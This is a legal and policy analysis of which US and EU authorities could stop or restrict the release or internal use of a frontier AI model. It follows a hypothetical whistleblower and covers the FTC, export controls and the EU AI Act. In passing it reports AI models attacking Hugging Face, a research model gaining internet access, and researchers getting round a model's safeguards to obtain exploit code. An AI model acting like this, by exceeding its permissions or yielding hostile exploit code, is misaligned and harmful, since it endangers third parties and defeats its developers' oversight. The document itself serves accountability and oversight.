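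Neither case is a simple precedent for an order against a frontier developer. The FTC made Everalbum delete its models because the company had built them with photos it had no right to use that way. A model that can plan a cyberattack may have lawful training data, so an order to delete it would need another justification. Rite Aid is the better precedent, because the FTC objected to the use of an unreliable system without proper precautions. But Rite Aid was using another company's technology in its own shops, and the FTC could point to customers who had already been harmed.

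Both companies also settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have imposed those terms on a company that fought back.

#### Whether the present FTC still uses these remedies

The FTC still has these powers, but it seems not to have ordered anyone to delete a model or stop using one since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. Its AI cases in that time have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. In 2025 it made Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, stop advertising 98% accuracy without evidence.

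In December 2025 the FTC also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing assistant. The order had barred Rytr from selling a service that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to post fake ones. The agency said that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Ferguson, who was chairman by then, had voted against the case as a commissioner, arguing that the FTC shouldn't treat a general tool as unlawful merely because some users might commit fraud with it.

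An employee who reports only that a model could help criminals would face that argument. Ferguson seems more receptive when a company's own AI agents have caused harm. In September 2026 he suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security tests that end in real hacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report. A report that a company broke a public promise would also fit the kind of case the FTC still brings.

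### The inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their products pose to consumers. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers the research group METR. The FTC is acting under Section 5 of the FTC Act. BNN Bloomberg called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

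The FTC opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it began before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The FTC sent its first known compulsory demands on 14 October, at least twelve weeks after the inquiry began.

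The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages. They cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With the marketing materials, the FTC can compare what a company told the public with its incident records. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

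On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent similar demands to individuals at other AI companies but didn't name them. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares have to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't mean the FTC had asked for any change.

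An FTC official said the agency wasn't asking AI companies to stop or change anything while it investigated them, according to 杨's *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, a Chinese-language article relaying a New York Post report. The official also thought existing law was sufficient and didn't want the inquiry to weaken American dominance in AI. Ferguson has agreed that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems, but he accuses the leading developers of stoking fear to obtain regulations that would shut out smaller rivals.

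News coverage through early December mentions no FTC complaint, settlement or request for an injunction in the inquiry. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, asked a court on 28 September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safety measures, Walker reported. OpenAI announced the same day that it was halting the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results in safety tests. The company made that decision itself, and no agency is known to have ordered it.

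An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI suggests that the current one could take years. In 2023 the agency demanded OpenAI's advertisements, its public statements about the risks and limits of its products, and its research into how well consumers understood them, according to *ftc investigates possible chatgpt harms*, by the law firm FKKS. The investigation was still open more than two years later, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). It seems to have led to no public order.

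### Whether other regulators could halt a general-purpose model

| Agency | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Sales of a toy or appliance that a built-in model makes dangerous | A chatbot or model offered online, unless a court treats software as a product |
| Food and Drug Administration | Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment | The same model offered for general use |
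| Securities and Exchange Commission | False statements to investors, and for a time the sale or trading of shares | The model itself |

#### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a recall after a hearing. If a product poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death or severe injury, the agency can go straight to federal court to have it seized or to stop its sale. An insider would want someone to have similar powers over a frontier model.

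The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The word "article" suggests a physical object, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has considered software mainly as part of such objects, for example when a faulty update makes a heater overheat. A developer would argue that a model on its own servers isn't an article and that its customers buy access to a service.

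The argument that a chatbot is not a product is less secure than it once looked. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies under product liability law over her son's suicide, treating the app as a product only for her claims about its design. She sued under state law, which has its own definition of a product, so the ruling doesn't decide what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may do. Even if the CPSC could regulate a chatbot, its emergency power depends on a risk of death, illness or physical injury. A model that could empty bank accounts or shut down a company's computers might not meet that requirement.

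If a toy company put a frontier model inside a talking bear and the bear told children how to light matches, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could recall the bear, but the developer could still sell the model to other customers.

#### Medical uses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. If such a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it immediately, without first holding a hearing. It must offer the company a hearing within ten days, and can then expand the order to require a recall. No other US agency discussed here has such a direct power to halt software.

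Whether the FDA has that power depends largely on the maker's stated purpose for the product. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the service as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot doesn't normally become a medical device just because many people use it in place of a doctor. The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer if the company's advertising contradicts it, and an insider could supply internal plans that contradict it too. Even then, an order would cover the medical product, and the developer could keep offering the underlying model for other purposes. The FDA would have no reason to act on a cyberattack capability.

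#### Statements to investors

Anthropic's public listing in November 2026 gives its employees another authority to approach, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can act against a company that makes false or misleading statements to investors about something a reasonable investor would consider important. A concealed test failure could well meet that standard for a company that markets itself as safety-focused.

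A general warning to investors may not protect the company. In a 2021 case about a security flaw in Google's social network, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already occurred. A developer that tells investors its models "could" evade their safeguards has a similar problem if its staff know that one already has.

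The SEC can ask a court for an injunction against a continuing or imminent fraud. It can also suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, or halt a share offering whose registration documents are misleading. These measures put heavy pressure on managers, but none of them blocks the model's release. The company can tell investors about the failed test and release the model the same day, much as SB 53 lets it release a model once it has published a transparency report.

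Of these agencies, the SEC offers insiders the most. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Companies, including private ones, may not use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate agreements that had allegedly required staff to give up their right to whistleblower payments. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, whether to the SEC or to their own manager. Unlike SB 53's protections, this one doesn't depend on whether the employee works on safety.

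### The test case before the federal agencies

SB 53 would probably protect the employee's report to the FTC, because the FTC is a federal authority. The agency could send a demand for the test record within a day or two, but the company could negotiate over the demand's scope until the launch. To stop the launch, the FTC would have to go to court with little evidence beyond the employee's sworn statement.

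The FTC's lawyers would probably start with deception. The published framework promises customers that the company won't release a model like this one, and the planned release would break that promise in ten days, which satisfies the "about to violate" requirement. A judge might order the company to wait, but the company could then publish a new framework and a candid account of the test, and ask the judge to let the launch proceed. The FTC would have to argue unfairness instead, which means persuading the judge that a serious attack was likely and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh the harm, and one disputed test might not be enough evidence.

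California's Attorney General can get the same result more easily because, unlike the FTC, he has a presumption of public harm under *IT Corp.* and can base a claim on a violation of a state law such as SB 53. The FTC's leaders have also said they aren't trying to stop anyone. The agency seems more likely to demand the test record and call the company's lawyers than to sue before the launch. The call might be enough if managers already had doubts.

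If the company is publicly traded, the employee could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC can suspend trading in the company's stock for up to ten business days, though it is unlikely to do so on one person's account. The Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Food and Drug Administration would almost certainly reply that they have no authority over the model.

In version B, the company sells nothing, so the CPSC and FDA have no product to recall. The FTC could still object that the published framework misleads customers about how the company uses its models in-house, but the company could correct the framework and continue using its models as before. The SEC's position hardly changes, because a false statement to investors is unlawful whether or not the company releases the model.

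## US security, emergency and purchasing powers, and requests without legal force

The Commerce Department is the only US agency known to have taken a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide within hours. The department did not need a judge's approval and held no hearing. Other federal security powers are less suited to a domestic release, and officials have mostly relied on requests without legal force.

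| Power | Trigger | What it can block | Who decides | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A security risk from sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreign nationals | Foreign access without a licence | Commerce Department | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; civil penalties |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" wholly or substantially from abroad | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | President | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; civil penalties |
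| Defense Production Act | A need to promote the national defence | Other customers' orders, if they delay the government's; distribution of scarce materials | President, or an agency acting for him | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A risk of sabotage or manipulation in government systems | Government purchases | Head of the agency | Nothing to refuse; the government stops buying |

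### Export controls

#### How Commerce stopped two models

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence to export sensitive technology. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", or releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

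Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

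Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also made promises about later models. Commerce partly lifted the controls in a letter of 26 June, which recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

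The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought the technique could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

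Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, so its finding wasn't an insider report. But an employee's account could start the same process, and the company might not be able to respond before an order arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

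#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The government's case is strongest for a model's weights. They are the technology itself, so letting a foreign engineer in California work with them looks like a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, because they only send questions to the company's servers and get answers back.

The government could try to reach those users by arguing that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the export rules cover information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

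Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, not particular answers. In 2016 the bureau explained that having potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

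Congress also seems to have doubted that the law covered remote access. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bureau issued a rule on remote access in November, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as covering chips and servers and doesn't mention access to models.

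The regulation that Lutnick cited is also narrower than his order. It concerns military-intelligence uses linked to a listed group of countries, including China and Russia, whereas his order applied to every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

#### Why the order worked anyway

Anthropic chose to negotiate, and no court ruled on any of this. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian developers lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

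The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company could still sue on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk prosecution.

Internal checks were also light. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications get. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether he had judged competing models by the same standard.

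An export order formally restricts only foreign access, but one stopped the American release in June because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a similar order could leave a dangerous model on sale to Americans.

### Emergency economic powers

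The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, he can block a wide range of transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals.

A president could say that foreign hackers will use the new model against American targets. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, and a 2019 executive order already declares one over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. The Treasury has used IEEPA to restrict the supply of some cloud services to Russia, so the law might also cover remote access to a model.

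Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can regulate only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. It is hard to find such an interest when an American company sells an American customer access to a model on a US server. A government lawyer might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but on that theory IEEPA would cover the domestic business of most large American companies. The threat must also come substantially from abroad, and the risk that a model will escape its American developer's control originates in the United States.

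IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", which covers publications, films and artworks in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA. A developer would argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's written answers. The government would reply that it excludes some material that export law already controls for security reasons, which could include detailed instructions for an attack.

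The Supreme Court has also read IEEPA narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the act doesn't let the president impose tariffs. A Lawfare analysis considers whether the president could require developers to submit models for vetting. It quickly dismisses IEEPA and treats the Defense Production Act as the more serious candidate.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to speed up military production for the Korean War. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Under the act, the president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary "to promote the national defense".

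In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted those limits removed to get a less restricted model, which is roughly the opposite of what a worried insider wants.

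#### Could it hold back a release?

A priority order could delay a launch indirectly. If the government ordered enough work from a developer, the company might have too little computing power left to serve the public. The order would still have to be for something the government needed.

The allocation power comes closer to a ban. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce respirators, masks and gloves in the country. An official might argue that a model with unusual hacking capabilities is just as important to national defence and that the government should decide who gets it first.

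The best answer to that argument is in the act. The president may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A model isn't scarce in that sense, because a developer can run another copy without reducing the Pentagon's supply. The chips it runs on may be scarce, but an order allocating them would have to be based on a shortage, not on the model's danger.

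#### Demanding information

The act is more useful to an insider as a source of evidence. To administer it, the president can demand reports and records and take testimony under oath. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power doesn't depend on the order.

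An official who had heard from an employee could therefore demand a particular test record, though getting it wouldn't stop the launch. The company might object that the request had little to do with defence production. That objection seems weaker for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, since the government needs to know whether its suppliers can withstand them.

### An executive order that binds officials, not developers

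On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing advanced models before release. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must also design a framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

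The order binds only federal officials, and developers choose whether to take part. It states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Skipping the review is therefore not a breach of law that an insider could report.

Leading developers agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in early August. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). That makes it hard for employees to know whether their company is breaking its commitments to the government.

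The export letter made the framework harder to refuse. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". Later in June the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the combination a de facto licensing regime. The description is fair to the extent that a developer who refuses has reason to fear an order, but the arrangement doesn't specify what a developer must prove, as a licensing law would.

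### Purchasing power and the supply-chain designation

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. The Pentagon did so after Anthropic kept its limits on military use, and went further by formally designating the company a supply-chain risk. It used two statutes to make the designation, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
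| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's, for national security systems | Any federal agency's, for information technology |
| Risk | Sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful (August 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had provisionally blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it in late August. She found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which Lin considered inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

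NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's argument that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware. On that view, the Pentagon has to trust the developer. At the appeals court in May, Anthropic's lawyer answered that an agency that doesn't trust a developer could buy from someone else. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first.

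The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The wording of § 4713 may have helped the government, because "any person" can include a supplier, while Anthropic is hard to describe as an adversary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

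The designation shuts Anthropic out of new defence contracts. It also affects Pentagon contractors. Mayer Brown (2026) warned them in March that their customers may tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered contracts. The designation doesn't make any other sale unlawful, and Anthropic was still able to release Fable 5 to the public three months after receiving it.

Both statutes concern people who might tamper with a product, so an exclusion would be an awkward response to an insider's warning that a model is dangerous even if no one tampers with it. An agency that believed the warning could decline to buy the model. The effect on the developer would depend on how much it earned from the government.

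### What the government has asked for

#### Testing agreements

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements.

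Participation is voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a model that does badly. But it belongs to the same department as the export bureau, and Kessler named it as the office that assesses models, so a bad result could lead to an export letter. CAISI can also help a developer. After Commerce restricted Fable 5, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

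An insider could make these tests more useful by telling CAISI what to look for. Government testers have access to the model for a few weeks at most, while an employee may already know which prompt produced the alarming result.

#### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. The companies promised:

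1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team to check that those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the accord's four promises is to delay a release. They could still matter indirectly, because the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception.

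The board committee could also give employees someone to approach above the managers who run the tests. That might have been useful at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord doesn't appear to give employees a right to contact the committee or to protect those who do.

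*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord were already doing some of what they promised. They left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

#### The NSA's request about cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In early December it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

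The companies answered publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

The NSA has no general power to stop private research, but it could ask other agencies to use their own powers. Export controls already cover some encryption technology. The companies' answer suggests that a request can change how they handle a danger without stopping the work that revealed it.

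### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has paused work on its own models for longer than any court or regulator has forced it to. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

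No government is known to have ordered either pause. California and the FTC were both investigating OpenAI by September, but neither had an order against it. The company decided what to pause and when to resume, so an employee who thought it had restarted too early could not have reported a breach of any order.

Unlike an export letter, these pauses halted training and testing, which take place before a model has any customers.

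### The test case under the security powers

The employee in the test case should go to the Commerce Department. SB 53 would probably protect a report to Commerce, as it would a report to the FTC. If the company has a testing agreement, CAISI may already have the model and could rerun the disputed test within days. Commerce could then send an "is informed" letter before the launch, without needing a judge's approval or the company's records.

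Export law also suits this danger, because a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the company couldn't yet claim that the model was already widely available. The company would have a good argument that remote use isn't an export, but it would probably postpone the launch and negotiate, as Anthropic did. If it could verify users' nationality, it might instead release the model on schedule to US citizens and permanent residents.

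Whether Commerce would act is much less certain. It has stopped a developer's models only once, when the government was already fighting that developer in court. Trump promised in September never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Officials might prefer to call the company and ask for a delay, and after June the company would have reason to listen.

The other powers would add little in ten days. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to help obtain the test record, and the Pentagon could decline to buy the model. To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president would have to connect the launch to a foreign threat, and an export letter could achieve the same result faster.

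In version B, the company has no customers to cut off, but the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce could require a licence before the company's foreign researchers used the model, and its legal case would be strongest for those who work directly with the weights. Their American colleagues could keep using the model.

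## Whether any authority can act on a model used only inside the company

California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use and requires large developers to report on it, but gives no official the power to stop it. The EU AI Act grants stronger powers, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model the developer never offers to outsiders. Most US federal powers depend on a sale, an export or a public statement.

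Companies often use a model in-house well before customers can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) says that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In-house versions can be more dangerous than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An in-house model may also have permission to change the company's code or start training runs.

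### The AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build around them. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. A company that keeps its model in-house can therefore argue that the rules for models do not apply because it has not placed the model on the market.

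| Provision | Effect | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service | The company, until it puts the model to work |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models and systems made and used solely for scientific research | The company, in narrow cases |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | The company |
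| Article 3(11) | Counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service | The Commission |
| Recital 97 | Treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that enters service | Mostly the Commission |
| Article 55 | Requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as its release | The Commission, if the Act applies |

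#### The three exclusions

Article 2(8) covers research *on* a model, while Article 2(6) covers research *with* one. Pistillo uses this distinction to argue that Article 2(8) stops protecting a company once its staff start relying on the model. Recital 25 supports that reading, because it requires a company to comply with the Act if its research leads to a system that it puts into service. It remains unclear whether the exclusion covers all earlier activities, from planning to the last round of safety training, or only some of them.

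To qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6), a company must have developed the model specifically for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. Even a model used only for research may not qualify, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop or improve a product. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to train the next commercial model more cheaply would be product-oriented.

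Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is a huge scientific project, so size is a poor guide to whether a project is scientific. Purpose can also be hard to determine, since a discovery about how models learn may be used in a product years later. But a company that uses its model to build another one for sale would struggle to call the work purely scientific, and Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

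Article 3(63) is the bigger obstacle for the Commission. If a model used for development falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, neither the duties in Article 55 nor the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models apply to it. The Commission could point out that Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. But the word "sole" doesn't appear in the article, and a recital can't override an article.

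#### How internal use might count as a release

Pistillo's most persuasive argument for coverage has four steps:

1. The company connects its model to tools, such as its code database, which makes the model part of an AI system.
2. The company lets its employees in the EU use that system, which puts the system into service for the company's own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the company has now placed the model on the market.
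4. The Act's duties for models apply, including Article 55 if the model belongs to the systemic-risk category.

This argument would apply to all but a few frontier models, because a model without tools isn't much use for automating research. The alternative also has the odd result that the Act could cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable models, which pose the greatest risk.

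A developer based in California would dispute the second step. If nobody in the EU uses the system, the company hasn't put it into service there. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems run abroad if someone uses their output in the EU. That might include a researcher in Paris who uses the results of an experiment the system ran in California. But the provision concerns systems, and it is uncertain whether it would also trigger the duties for models.

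The third step depends on Recital 97, which also helps the company. It exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could reply that writing the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. It could also cite the recital's next sentence, under which models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". That seems to rule out the exemption for frontier developers, although a company would argue that no obligation is "relevant" to a model outside the Act.

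A broader argument is that internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market, even without a system. Under the AI Act, a company makes a model available by supplying it for use on the EU market as part of "a commercial activity", and the EU's law on products linked to deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. According to Pistillo, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. The exemption in Recital 97 probably applies to that example too. Pistillo concedes that this argument strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

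The Commission has the better case when European staff use a frontier model to develop commercial products, but the company does when all the use takes place outside the EU.

#### Duties that last for a model's whole life

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that, in its view, a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, usually months before release.

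This leaves open whether the Act covers a model that its developer will never release. A company that plans a release can expect the Commission to ask afterwards how it handled risks during training. A company that plans none can argue that the Commission may ask only after a release.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves the same gap. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. But the code applies only to models that the Act covers, so a company that successfully argues that the Act doesn't cover its model has no duty under the code either.

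The code also gives the AI Office less information about in-house models. A signatory's Model Report, which contains detailed test results, must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to develop the model itself over the next six months. But Kwon and Casper note that the report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model used only in-house, the office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which might not mention the model.

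### Three kinds of unreleased model

#### A model the company never releases

The company would rely on the exclusion in Article 3(63), but the wording doesn't fit perfectly. The exclusion applies to research "before" a model is placed on the market, which suggests a stage that ends in a release. A company that uses a model for two years without intending to release it can't easily describe those years as preparation for the market.

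Even if the Commission established that the Act applied, a withdrawal or recall would achieve nothing, because no customer has the model. The Commission would have to request mitigation measures instead. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these could include cutting off a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. That would also restrict an in-house model, without requiring the company to stop using it.

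#### An unreleased version of a released model

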